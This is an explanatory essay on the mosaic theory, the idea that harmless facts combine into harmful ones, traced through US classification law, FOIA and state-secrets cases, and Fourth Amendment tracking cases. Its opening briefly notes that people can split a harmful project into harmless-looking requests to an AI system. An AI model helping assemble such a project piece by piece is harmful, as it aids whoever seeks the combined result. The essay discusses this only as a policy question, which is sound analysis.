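# The mosaic theory: when harmless facts become harmful together, in secrecy law, privacy law and AI assistance

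## What the mosaic theory claims, and the law it works in

The mosaic theory is the claim that individually harmless pieces of information can be harmful, revealing or intrusive when combined. The name comes from the tiles of a mosaic, which show a picture only when they lie side by side. American agencies have used the theory since the 1970s to keep records secret. Since 2010, some American judges have also used it to decide when the police need a warrant to track a person. In both settings, an official or judge has to choose between assessing each fact or act separately (item-by-item judgement) and assessing a group of them as a whole (aggregate judgement).

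The same choice arises with AI systems that answer requests one at a time, because a person can divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Whoever sets the rules for such a system has to decide whether to judge each request alone or the project it serves.

### Three facts about an official

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to hide the identity of one of its officials, who lives in a region with a million working adults. Over a year, three documents become public. One mentions the district where the official lives, another the official's profession, and the third that the official takes a train to the capital every Tuesday. Each fact fits thousands of people. In this invented example, 4,000 of the million live in the district, 2,000 practise the profession and 10,000 make the Tuesday trip.

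Now put them together. The district holds one worker in 250, the profession one in 500 and the Tuesday train one in 100. If the three traits are independent of each other, the number of other people who should fit all three by chance is

1,000,000 × 1/250 × 1/500 × 1/100 = 0.08.

There is therefore about a 92% chance that only the official fits. Someone with all three documents and a decent directory can probably find the name.

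The harm comes from combining the documents. Whichever document is released last completes the identification, but a reviewer who looks at it alone sees a fact that fits thousands of people. The risk also depends on facts that aren't in any of the documents. If half the profession lives in that district because its main laboratory is there, then 1,000 people fit the first two facts and about ten of them also take the Tuesday train. The official is then much harder to identify, although the agency has released the same facts.

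In this example, the facts together reveal a connection between a person and a secret job that no single fact reveals. Executive Order 13526, the presidential order that governs official secrets, applies the same idea to compilations, which are collections of existing unclassified items. According to the text in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*, officials may classify a compilation if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not, and if that connection meets the ordinary standards for secrecy.

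Repetition can also make a harmless fact revealing. One train journey on a Tuesday means little, but twenty of them show a routine, from which an observer can predict where the official will be next week. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned this way about a GPS device on a car, which the police had monitored for nearly a month. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*, an essay on surveillance law, discusses that case alongside *Klayman v. Obama*, a later case about the National Security Agency's mass collection of telephone records. In *Klayman*, the quantity of data mattered most. A file of nearly everyone's calls lets its holder answer questions about anyone, including questions nobody had in mind when the collection began.

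Connection, pattern and quantity often occur together, as they do in a month of GPS data, but a rule written for one can fail to cover the others. A limit on the amount of data would not cover the three documents about the official, which might fit on a page, nor would a rule about hidden connections cover an enormous file that reveals nothing beyond its own entries.

### A description and an argument

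Few people dispute the theory as an account of how analysts work. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial insofar as it states a fact about the world. The FBI tried to demonstrate that fact in the 1970s with a test called Operation Mosaic, which its director, William Webster, described in a 1982 article. According to the court opinion in FindLaw's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, Webster explained how people could learn about sensitive FBI sources by combining innocuous-looking releases with other releases or with what they already knew. The releases were made under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. But the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), a summary of a district court's ruling on a request for records about the test, describes the operation as a "research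 and public relations effort". The test is evidence that such combinations are possible, but weak evidence of how often outsiders make them.

According to Jaffer, the government has cited the theory to withhold information, to silence people who would otherwise have a right to speak, and to collect information that people would otherwise keep to themselves. The fact that combinations can be revealing is not enough to justify any of these actions. To justify withholding one document, an agency has to believe that an adversary holds or can get the other pieces, that the combination would reveal something the adversary does not know, that harm would follow, and that withholding that document would prevent it. In the example, withholding the official's profession achieves nothing if a professional register already lists it.

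Without those further steps the argument has no limit, since almost any fact could be part of some mosaic. David Pozen, who wrote the first detailed study of the theory in 2005, thinks it "essentially valid". But in his abstract, reproduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he says that agencies and courts have applied it in unfalsifiable ways.

### Classification, FOIA and state secrets

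Presidents, not Congress, have written most of the American rules on secrecy. The most notable exception, according to Lauren Harper in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers. President Obama issued the current order, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009. It was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification, described it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules.

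The order sets four conditions for making something secret:

- An official with classification authority takes the decision. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates have that authority, and some of them can delegate it in writing.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources and methods, or foreign relations.
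- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and can identify or describe that damage.

The expected damage determines the classification level: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment.

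Few classification decisions involve a fresh finding of harm. Most are "derivative", meaning that people who copy or summarise secret material carry its markings over to the new document, which needs no special authority. For 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, Harper gives 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. The oversight office then stopped publishing the counts because the agencies' data were too poor. When an official classifies a combination of facts, people can carry that decision into many later documents without anyone reconsidering whether the combination is dangerous.

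FOIA, by contrast, favours disclosure. Congress enacted it in 1966 and required agencies to disclose a large part of what they hold (Barczewski, 2024, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*). According to CSOSA, a federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, any person has a right to agency records, enforceable in court, except where one of nine exemptions or three special law enforcement exclusions applies. Since anyone may ask, an agency has to assume that whatever it gives to one requester could reach a foreign intelligence service, and this assumption gives the mosaic argument its force in FOIA cases.

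Three of the exemptions matter here. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, so FOIA disputes about national security are usually about whether the agency followed the executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, such as the law on intelligence sources and methods. Exemption 7 covers records compiled for law enforcement, but only where release threatens one of six listed harms, including interference with an investigation, exposure of a confidential source, an unwarranted invasion of privacy and danger to someone's life. Congress has since added a general condition, quoted in FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, that an agency may withhold a record only if it "reasonably foresees" harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure.

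Both systems tend to judge information item by item. The executive order tells agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not, and FOIA tells them to consider releasing part of a record when they cannot release all of it. An agency that makes a mosaic claim is asking for an exception so that it can withhold a portion that would be released if judged on its own.

In court, the agency must prove that it classified the information properly. But according to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 1, courts ask only whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause harm, and they accept that any such forecast is "speculative to some extent". A judge can accept the agency's assessment without agreeing with it, provided that it is reasonable, specific, plausible and in good faith. Lawyers call it deference when a court accepts an agency's prediction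 of harm without testing it closely. A mosaic claim requires more deference than an ordinary secrecy claim, because the agency must also predict what unknown people already know and what they will put together.

The state secrets privilege applies in lawsuits rather than to requests for records. Judges developed it, and the leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). To invoke it, the head of a department must personally consider the matter and formally claim a reasonable danger that disclosing the evidence would harm national security. If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence stays out, however badly the other side needs it. Sometimes the whole case ends there, because the parties cannot argue it without the secret. The stakes can therefore be higher than under FOIA, since a plaintiff may lose any remedy for an injury rather than just access to a document.

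### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment is the main constitutional limit on the government's collection of facts. Bomboy (2026), in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, quotes its full text, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects, against unreasonable searches and seizures". If a police act is not a search, the amendment's limits on searches do not apply to it and officers can do it as often as they like. If it is a search for evidence of a crime, they generally need a warrant, which is advance permission from a neutral magistrate, who must find probable cause and say specifically what the officers may search. A court may exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but it will often admit the evidence if the officers relied on a defective warrant in good faith.

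In early cases, courts asked whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretap case, changed the question to whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". As Justice Kagan restates the test in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), an intrusion generally counts as a search when a person tries to keep something private and society is prepared to recognise that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

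The third-party doctrine removes much of that protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips that the bank kept. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it held the same about the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. The Court reasoned that people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on. It has since refused to apply the doctrine to mobile-phone location records, starting with *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

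If courts apply the doctrine item by item, ten thousand bank records are as unprotected as one. Yet a file of ten thousand payments may show a person's illnesses, politics and friendships. The mosaic theory lets a defendant argue that the file deserves protection even though its individual entries have none.

### The same theory on both sides

The government uses the theory to withhold facts about itself, and citizens use it to limit what the government collects about them. In a passage that emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes, the judges in *Maynard* likened their reasoning to the mosaic theory "often invoked by the Government" in national security cases. The Just Security essay argues from consistency that if the theory justifies official secrecy, then the bulk collection of telephone records raises real privacy concerns too.

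The argument works for the factual claim but applies less easily to the legal conclusions, because a judge in a tracking case has much more evidence to assess. The police assemble the facts, and the court can examine what they gathered and over how many days. In a FOIA case, the assembler is a hypothetical adversary whose knowledge nobody in the courtroom can check. The consequences of wrongly accepting a mosaic claim also differ. If a judge wrongly accepts an agency's claim, the public doesn't get the record, and the requester, who has never seen it, has little evidence to rebut the claim. If a judge wrongly accepts a defendant's claim, the police have to get a warrant they did not need, or may lose evidence they gathered without one.

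## Courts accept the argument for secrecy (1972–1985)

Between 1972 and 1985, federal judges turned an observation about how intelligence analysts work into a reason to trust the agencies that employ them. *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation* (2012), an article on the idea's history, also describes this move from intelligence analysis into the courtroom. The government won all four cases that established the argument. In a fifth case, over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, it won an injunction but later dropped the case because a newspaper had published the secret.

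### Marchetti: a former CIA officer's article

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969, for a time as executive assistant to its deputy director. When he joined, he signed a promise not to reveal classified information without permission. After resigning he published a novel about an invented "National Intelligence Agency" and a magazine article criticising the real one. In March 1972 he sent an account of his experiences as an agent to *Esquire* and six other publishers. He also submitted an outline for a book.

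The government said the unpublished article contained classified details of intelligence sources, methods and operations. In May a trial judge ordered Marchetti to submit anything he wrote about the CIA or intelligence, including fiction, thirty days before releasing it to anyone. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, upheld the substance of that order in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). But it limited the order to classified information that was not already public, because Marchetti still had the same right as any other citizen to criticise the CIA.

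If the CIA refused permission, Marchetti could go to court, but the judge could decide only whether the information was classified and whether an earlier disclosure had made it public, not whether it deserved to be classified. Chief Judge Haynsworth limited review mainly because he thought the Constitution gave the executive branch control over classification. He also thought judges were, in practice, poorly equipped to acquire the broad knowledge needed to judge an item's importance. The importance of one item often depends on knowing many others, so something that looks "trivial to the uninformed" may matter a great deal to a person with "a broad view of the scene".

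Haynsworth used this reasoning to explain why judges should not examine classification decisions at all, in a case about a contract Marchetti had signed. He did not apply it to any detail in Marchetti's article. Judge Craven agreed with the result but not with a complete bar on review. He would have presumed each classification reasonable and let a challenger rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence. He wrote that courts could protect reasonable secrets without protecting "the frivolous and the absurd".

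The Supreme Court declined to hear Marchetti's appeal, according to the CIA's *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law*. Marchetti and John Marks, a former State Department employee, published their book in 1974. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence* calls the book the first publication the American government censored before it appeared.

### Halkin: the anti-war activists' messages

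The word "mosaic" entered the argument for secrecy in a lawsuit by 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War. They alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages without warrants, at the request of other agencies and with the help of three communications companies.

Congressional hearings had already made much of the story public. From 1967 to 1973, in an operation called MINARET, the NSA searched intercepted foreign communications for names on watchlists. In all, about 1,200 Americans were on the lists, and the NSA sent out about 2,000 reports. In another operation, SHAMROCK, the companies gave the NSA the telegrams entering or leaving the country. The plaintiffs still didn't know whether the NSA had taken their own messages, and without that fact they had no case. The Secretary of Defense refused to confirm or deny it and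 claimed the state secrets privilege.

The trial judge read secret statements and heard the NSA's deputy director in private. He accepted the privilege claim for MINARET but rejected it for SHAMROCK, because congressional committees had revealed so much about that operation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the privilege for both operations in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978).

The plaintiffs had argued that the NSA would reveal nothing about its methods by confirming or denying that it had their messages. Judge Robb called this naive, because people who exchange messages know which circuits carried them. A foreign government that had corresponded with several plaintiffs could therefore compare the answers. Suppose it had written to one by cable, to another by satellite and to a third by radio. If the NSA admitted having the first two sets of messages and denied having the third, the foreign government would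 know to use radio.

Robb added that intelligence work in the computer age was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger adventures. Analysts fit together thousands of innocuous-looking pieces to see how the whole operates. He quoted Haynsworth's passage from *Marchetti*, although these plaintiffs had signed no secrecy agreement, and held that courts owe "utmost deference" to claims of military or diplomatic secrets.

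His point about circuits is a good mosaic argument because he identifies the pieces, the people who would hold them and the secret they would expose. But it fits MINARET better than SHAMROCK. A Senate report had disclosed that, through SHAMROCK, the NSA received virtually all telegraph traffic to, from or through the United States between 1945 and 1975. If the NSA was taking nearly everything, a foreign government would learn little about which telegraph routes to avoid from an admission that the agency had a particular telegram.

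The plaintiffs also pointed to another lawsuit, in which the government had admitted that the NSA acquired six of a man's communications. They argued that the admission had not harmed national security. The panel replied that the government may disclose such a fact in one case and refuse to do so in another.

In January 1979 the full court declined to rehear the case. Judge Bazelon, who had read the secret statements, dissented, joined by Chief Judge Wright. He accused the panel of a "willing suspension of disbelief". He objected that it had ignored how badly the plaintiffs needed the information and had given people alleging constitutional violations weaker judicial review than a merely curious person would get under FOIA.

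### Halperin: the lawyers' bills

FOIA review was also lenient. In 1976 Morton Halperin asked the CIA for its fee agreements with outside lawyers and the bills they had sent since June 1972. The CIA released papers about unclassified legal work, along with its standard contract for secret work. It withheld the names and fees of lawyers who had helped with covert activities.

The CIA had fairly concrete reasons for withholding the lawyers' names. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980), the lawyers arranged name changes for defectors, set up companies, bought property and settled the affairs of operatives who had died abroad. A foreign intelligence service that learned a lawyer's name could look for his other contacts and work out what else he did for the CIA.

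To justify withholding the fees, the CIA argued that an analyst could infer the size and nature of an operation from the size of its legal bill. Judge Wilkey conceded that this argument was weaker than the one for withholding the names, but he accepted it because a piece of intelligence, like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, may help someone to place other pieces even when it is "not of obvious importance in itself". He thought a fee, combined with other small leads, could well help to identify a covert transaction.

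Robb had explained in *Halkin* how the pieces would fit together, but Wilkey did not say what the other leads were or which kind of transaction a fee would expose. He could have decided the point without the jigsaw argument, because he also held that a separate statute, which lets the CIA keep salaries secret, covered the fees.

Halperin objected that all this was speculation. Wilkey answered that every forecast of harm is partly speculative, a point the Justice Department still repeats in its guide to Exemption 1. He also did not require evidence of past harm. A CIA official had testified that a competent hostile service works without drawing attention to itself, "and we have no way of knowing". The CIA won because its statements were plausible and reasonably detailed, and Halperin had no evidence to contradict them or to show bad faith.

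### Sims: the researchers and their universities

The Supreme Court took up the argument in a case about MKULTRA, a research programme on controlling human behaviour that the CIA financed from 1953 to 1966. Some of the programme's researchers gave LSD to people without their knowledge, and at least two people died as a result of the experiments. MKULTRA had 149 subprojects, involving at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers.

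John Sims, a lawyer, and Sidney Wolfe, a doctor, requested the names in 1977. The CIA released all the surviving grant proposals and contracts and named the 59 institutions that consented. It withheld the names of the other 21 institutions and of every researcher, relying on a statute that made its director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods".

In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the lower court's definition of "intelligence sources," which covered only people whose information the CIA could not have obtained without promising confidentiality. Chief Justice Burger, writing for seven justices, defined a source as anyone who provided, or was engaged to provide, information the CIA needed for its intelligence work. The researchers qualified, so the CIA could withhold their names.

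The Court applied mosaic reasoning to the institutions. An observer who knew about the project and learned that some of it took place at a particular university could often deduce who had done the work. This is believable because there were fewer than two and a half researchers per institution on average, and anyone could read the proposals describing their experiments. The Department of Justice had argued in its brief that the CIA must be able to withhold "apparently innocuous information" that would let an observer infer a source. Burger agreed in almost the same words, with "superficially" in place of "apparently".

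Burger quoted Wilkey on pieces that seem unimportant. He also quoted Haynsworth by way of *Halkin*, so a remark from a dispute over an employment contract became part of the Supreme Court's reasoning. Burger wrote that decisions by the CIA's director deserved "great deference" because the director knows "the whole picture" and judges do not. He added that even an explanation of why a fact must stay secret might tell a foreign service something useful. Sims and Wolfe argued that the CIA could hardly withhold 21 institutions after naming 59. Burger answered that governments sometimes have good reasons to release sensitive information, and that releasing some does not oblige them to release the rest.

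Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed only with the outcome. He accepted that the CIA could withhold facts that would lead someone to a confidential source, so he did not dispute the mosaic reasoning itself, but he objected to combining it with such a broad definition of a source. He reasoned that nearly anything in the CIA's files might help an observer discover something about where it gets information, which made the protected class "boundless" and seemed to include newspapers, road maps and telephone books.

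Marshall also noted that the CIA had avoided a harder test. It had once classified the researchers' names, then declassified them, and it declined the trial judge's invitation to classify them again. If it had reclassified them and relied on Exemption 1, it would have had to meet the ordinary standard of expected damage. It relied instead on the statute on sources and methods, which did not require it even to assert damage.

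### The Progressive: the hydrogen bomb article

In these four cases the government was protecting its own files or the knowledge of a former employee. In 1979 it tried to stop an outsider from publishing information he said he had put together himself. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". On 27 February the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to have the technical details checked. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

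The suit relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has released it. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained why this was unusual. The government had only to show that the article's contents met the statutory definition and that the magazine had the knowledge of likely harm the Act required. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information, or that Morland had got it from a leak.

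According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government claimed the power to censor even public information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. This was the mosaic theory in its boldest form, but the government also made the more ordinary argument that the article contained a core of information nobody had ever published. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written about the hydrogen bomb, supported this second argument in a sworn statement.

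Judge Warren granted the injunction on 26 March, mostly because he concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to assemble the facts, which included telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones and asking the right questions. As an example of what such skill can achieve, Warren mentioned the scientist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

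Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think anyone could build one from the article alone. Only five countries had the weapon at the time. If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, and as far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. If he wrongly allowed publication, he could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called the difference between these two mistakes a "disparity of risk".

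The magazine's lawyers learned that two government reports had stood on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because of a declassification error. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three of the concepts that the government considered the essential secret. In June Warren nevertheless refused to lift the injunction, in a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He relied on *Alfred Knopf Inc v. Colby*, the 1975 sequel to *Marchetti*. The Fourth Circuit had held in *Knopf* that classified information becomes public only through official disclosure, and Warren thought that a mistaken declassification did not count. He admitted that he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read the reports.

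He also dismissed newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the same concepts, because they were speculative and only Morland's gave a full and accurate account of all three. The injunction also covered comments on other people's guesses. In a June recording from the public radio network MPR (1979), Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said he was not allowed to say whether one newspaper's article was accurate.

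The case ended because of a letter about the bomb that Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, had written to a senator and copied to several newspapers. The Madison *Press Connection* printed it in full on 16 September, according to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The next day the Justice Department said it would drop the case, along with a similar one against a student newspaper in Berkeley, The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reports. Its spokesman said publication had made the dispute moot. Morland's article appeared in November, and no appeals court ever ruled on whether the government may censor a compilation of public facts.

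It is still uncertain whether Morland's article was a true mosaic. Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* that officials suspected sympathetic government scientists of helping the writers, who insisted they had used only public information. The finding that the article was accurate is also open to question, because a later bulletin from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) mentions "Howard Morland's original errors" in describing the bomb.

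### The argument for deference, step by step

Put together, the opinions in the secrecy cases amount to an argument with four steps:

1. Foreign intelligence services collect harmless-looking facts and combine them to uncover secrets.
2. The agency knows the wider picture and can tell which facts are dangerous. A judge does not and cannot.
3. A judge who wrongly orders disclosure cannot take the fact back, whereas an agency can release a wrongly withheld record later.
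4. The judge should therefore accept the agency's prediction of harm if it is plausible and made in good faith.

Intelligence services surely do combine scattered facts in general, but a court has to decide about one legal bill or one telegram. None of the four opinions describes a foreign service exposing an American secret in this way. *The Progressive* case also suggests that combining facts can be difficult, since the government itself argued there that Morland's success did not put the bomb's workings within everyone's reach. So the danger depends on who is combining the facts, and an agency that has a particular adversary in mind ought to be able to name it.

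The CIA knows its own secrets far better than any judge does, but it does not know which pieces a foreign service already holds. In *Halperin*, the agency did not have to prove past harm because of testimony that it has "no way of knowing" when a hostile service is at work. That testimony also weakens the agency's claim to know what one more fact would add.

Judges can also learn more than the argument assumes. In 1974 Congress amended FOIA, over President Ford's veto, so that courts could inspect classified records and decide for themselves whether the classification was proper. In *Halkin* the trial judge and Judge Bazelon studied the secret evidence and were unpersuaded about SHAMROCK, while the panel studied it and upheld the claim. Their disagreement shows that judges could form a view of the evidence, though it doesn't show who was right.

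Disclosure cannot be undone, but how much this matters depends on the size of the harm. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a fact completes a damaging picture, *H* the harm that would follow and *B* the value of releasing it. Release is a mistake when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*. With a hydrogen bomb, *H* is so large that even a tiny *p* justifies secrecy, which was Warren's point. Withholding a lawyer's bill requires a much higher *p*. A court that defers accepts the agency's estimates of both *p* and *H*, and Bazelon complained in *Halkin* that the panel had not considered *B* at all. Withholding can also be irreversible, as it was for the activists, who lost their chance to prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages.

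The most serious weakness is in the conclusion. Consider what a requester could offer as evidence that a mosaic claim is false:

- The fact looks trivial. Under *Marchetti*, dangerous facts often look trivial to outsiders.
- The fact has already appeared in print. Under *Knopf*, that does not make it public unless an official disclosed it.
- The government has released similar facts before. Under *Halkin* and *Sims*, it may still withhold this one.
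- No harm has ever followed from such a release. Under *Halperin*, nobody would expect to see the harm.
- The agency has not fully explained the danger. Under *Sims*, the explanation might itself be dangerous.

Each answer is reasonable alone, and some are plainly right. For example, a former CIA officer who confirms a rumour does add information. But together, the answers leave a requester with almost nothing to argue except that the agency acted in bad faith or described the harm too vaguely. David Pozen called such claims unfalsifiable because a judge has no way to find a well-written one false.

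There are still serious arguments for deference. An agency often cannot prove what its adversary holds, even when the danger is real, so courts applying a strict standard of proof would release some facts that do expose people. Burger added in *Sims* that the harm from a mistake extends to other informants. If informants see even a small chance that a court will name them, many will refuse to help, including those whom no court would ever have named. Secret hearings are also a poor way to test an agency's evidence, because the judge hears from only one side.

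These are good reasons to give weight to an agency's view of what a fact would reveal, but much weaker reasons to accept a claim that never says what that is. A judge could require the agency to state, in private if necessary, which secret it is protecting, which other pieces an adversary would need and how they fit together. In *Sims*, the CIA could easily explain that the project and the university together point to the researcher. On the legal fees in *Halperin*, it offered little beyond the suggestion that large bills indicate large operations.

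The mosaic claim in *Sims* was unusually specific, so courts could have required that specificity and still decided the case the same way. Instead, lower courts took the phrase "great deference" from *Sims* and could apply it to less specific claims. By 2005 agencies were making mosaic claims more aggressively, and Pozen, in the abstract posted on Free Government Information, argued "against precedent" for closer judicial scrutiny of them.

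## Classifying a compilation of unclassified facts (1982 to today)

While courts were accepting agencies' mosaic claims, the agencies needed rules for their own staff. An official who has copied forty unclassified facts onto one sheet has to decide whether the sheet is now secret and, if so, explain why the facts didn't need protection before. Successive presidents have set the rule in executive orders, and it has become more specific over time.

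### From "context" to "association"

President Reagan's Executive Order 12356 (1982) let officials classify information whose disclosure could cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information", a phrase the previous order lacked. Some officials took the phrase as permission to classify compilations. Arvin Quist, the classification officer at a nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, disagreed in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991). He thought the phrase covered only associations, where a normally harmless fact becomes sensitive because of the particular thing it is linked to.

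The Defense Department wrote its own rule the same year. Compilations of unclassified items would normally stay unclassified, but officials could classify one in unusual circumstances if the combination provided an "added factor". Neither phrase gave officials much guidance, because every fact has a context and almost anything could be an added factor.

President Clinton's Executive Order 12958 (1995) introduced the more exact added-association test, under which a compilation can be classified only if it reveals a sensitive connection that no individual item reveals. President Bush reissued the order with amendments as *Executive Order 13292* (2003), and President Obama carried the test into section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the current order. NASA's version of the test, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), adds that a compilation is "an aggregate of pre-existing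 unclassified items of information".

The test applies to documents that bring facts together. It does not apply when an agency withholds a single fact, as the CIA did with its lawyers' bills. The stricter rule therefore covers the less speculative case. A compilation contains all the pieces, so a reviewer can check whether they reveal the secret.

### Applying the test

Suppose the Air Force is building three coastal radar stations, called Alder, Birch and Cedar. It has announced the programme and the sites, but the date when each station will start work is secret. A station can start once its generators, antennas and encryption equipment have all arrived. Each delivery has its own unclassified notice, which gives the contractor, the site and the month. A planner copies the nine notices into one table:

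| Contractor | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator maker | January | September | April |
| Antenna maker | May | February | August |
| Encryption maker | March | June | December |

The latest month in each column is the month when that station will be complete: May for Alder, September for Birch and December for Cedar. To classify the table, an official would work through these steps:

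1. **List the items.** There are nine deliveries. If the table had a title that added a fact, such as the name of a secret programme, the title would be an item too.
2. **Confirm that each item is unclassified.** If one of the notices is already secret, the table is secret for that reason and the official does not need the test.
3. **Name the connection that the whole reveals.** Here it is the month when each station can start work. A general remark that the table "gives the full picture" would not identify an association.
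4. **Show that no item reveals it.** The notice about Alder's antennas tells a reader that the station will not be ready before May. It does not tell the reader whether the generators will be there by then.
5. **State the damage.** From May until September only Alder will be working, so a foreign air force that had the table would know which stretches of coast were unwatched, and for how long.
6. **Record the reasons.** The order requires a concise reason that cites at least one of its categories, such as military plans. Under ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the rule that implements the order, the official need not write a description of the damage at the time, but must be able to supply one if somebody challenges the decision.
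7. **Mark the document.** The official adds the level, their own identity, the office, a declassification date and a marking that shows which portions are classified.

The last step produces a document with nine lines marked unclassified under the heading "Secret". Without an explanation, the next user may think the heading is a mistake, or may copy all nine lines into a new document because each is harmless on its own. The order allows officials to leave out the reason if it would itself reveal a secret, so a compilation can circulate without an explanation of which facts must stay apart.

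The planner usually cannot make this decision alone. The current Code of Federal Regulations treats classification by compilation as derivative, meaning it must rest on guidance that an authorised official has already issued. If a guide lists the stations' starting dates as secret, the planner can apply that guidance, but if the table reveals a "new aspect" that meets the criteria for classification, the planner must refer it to an official with original classification authority.

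Someone with authorised access who thinks the decision is wrong can challenge it within the agency and then appeal to an interagency panel. Members of the public can reach the same panel by asking for a declassification review. But the panel is slow. In August 2026 it had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, according to ISOO, and over half had come to it because an agency missed its own deadline.

### The same facts, rearranged

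Suppose the planner splits the table into three lists, with the contractors and sites in alphabetical order and the nine months in calendar order. There are 1,680 ways to divide the nine months among the three sites, three to each, and only 36 give the right completion month for every site. A reader can still see that the last delivery is in December, but the notice about Cedar's encryption equipment already showed that. Because the lists reveal no new connection, the official would stop at the third step and the lists would stay unclassified.

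Sorting the original nine lines by contractor would not have been enough, because anyone could undo that with a spreadsheet. The planner has to remove the link between site and month, which makes the table much less useful.

A court drew a similar distinction in *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), which Quist describes. Morton Halperin, who had also asked for the CIA's legal bills, wanted the titles of the policy memoranda that the council had issued since January 1969. The council refused to release even the unclassified titles, arguing that a complete list would show foreign analysts which issues worried the United States and how its government reacted to events. The court agreed, but left Halperin free to ask for any document that listed the unclassified titles in "scrambled" sequence and edited form. The titles were in chronological order with their dates, so a reader could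 match them to the news of the day. Quist thought the list was sensitive because of these dates.

### Should officials have classified the items instead?

Quist objects to classifying compilations at all. If a collection of unclassified facts reveals a secret, he argues, someone should already have classified at least one of those facts. An adversary who can get the separate facts can put them together without seeing the government's list. Classifying the list therefore costs money without protecting anything. People also stop taking classification seriously when they see it on information that the government obviously cannot protect.

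He supports this with a Department of Energy rule, sometimes called the keystone principle, that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If someone cuts a secret photograph into jigsaw pieces, at least one piece has to stay secret so that nobody can complete the picture from the rest.

Quist also argues that because releasing an unclassified item by definition does no damage to national security, and zeros add up to zero, releasing a compilation of such items does no damage either. This assumes that the damage from a group of facts is the sum of the damage from each, which the mosaic theory denies. The nine radar notices together reveal three starting dates, though no single notice reveals any of them. His practical argument, that a stamp on the table does nothing about the notices, is much better.

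In the radar example his remedy works well. The keystones are the last deliveries to each station: Alder's antennas, Birch's generators and Cedar's encryption equipment. If the Air Force classifies those three notices, it can publish the other six without revealing when any station will start. But an official who read only the notice about Alder's antennas could not know that it was the last delivery. To find the keystones, somebody has to look at the whole schedule before any notice goes out. So the objection is a reason to make the aggregate judgement earlier, when officials can still act on it, rather than to judge item by item.

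Quist accepts that this is demanding. He says an official should assume that every reader is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified information. He suspects that the Defense Department relied on compilations because it marked documents paragraph by paragraph. An official who judges each paragraph in isolation can miss how it connects with the others, and then has to classify the compilation to correct the error. Partly for this reason, the Department of Energy did not mark paragraphs in its documents on nuclear weapons data. Every agency now has to mark portions, so they all face the risk he described.

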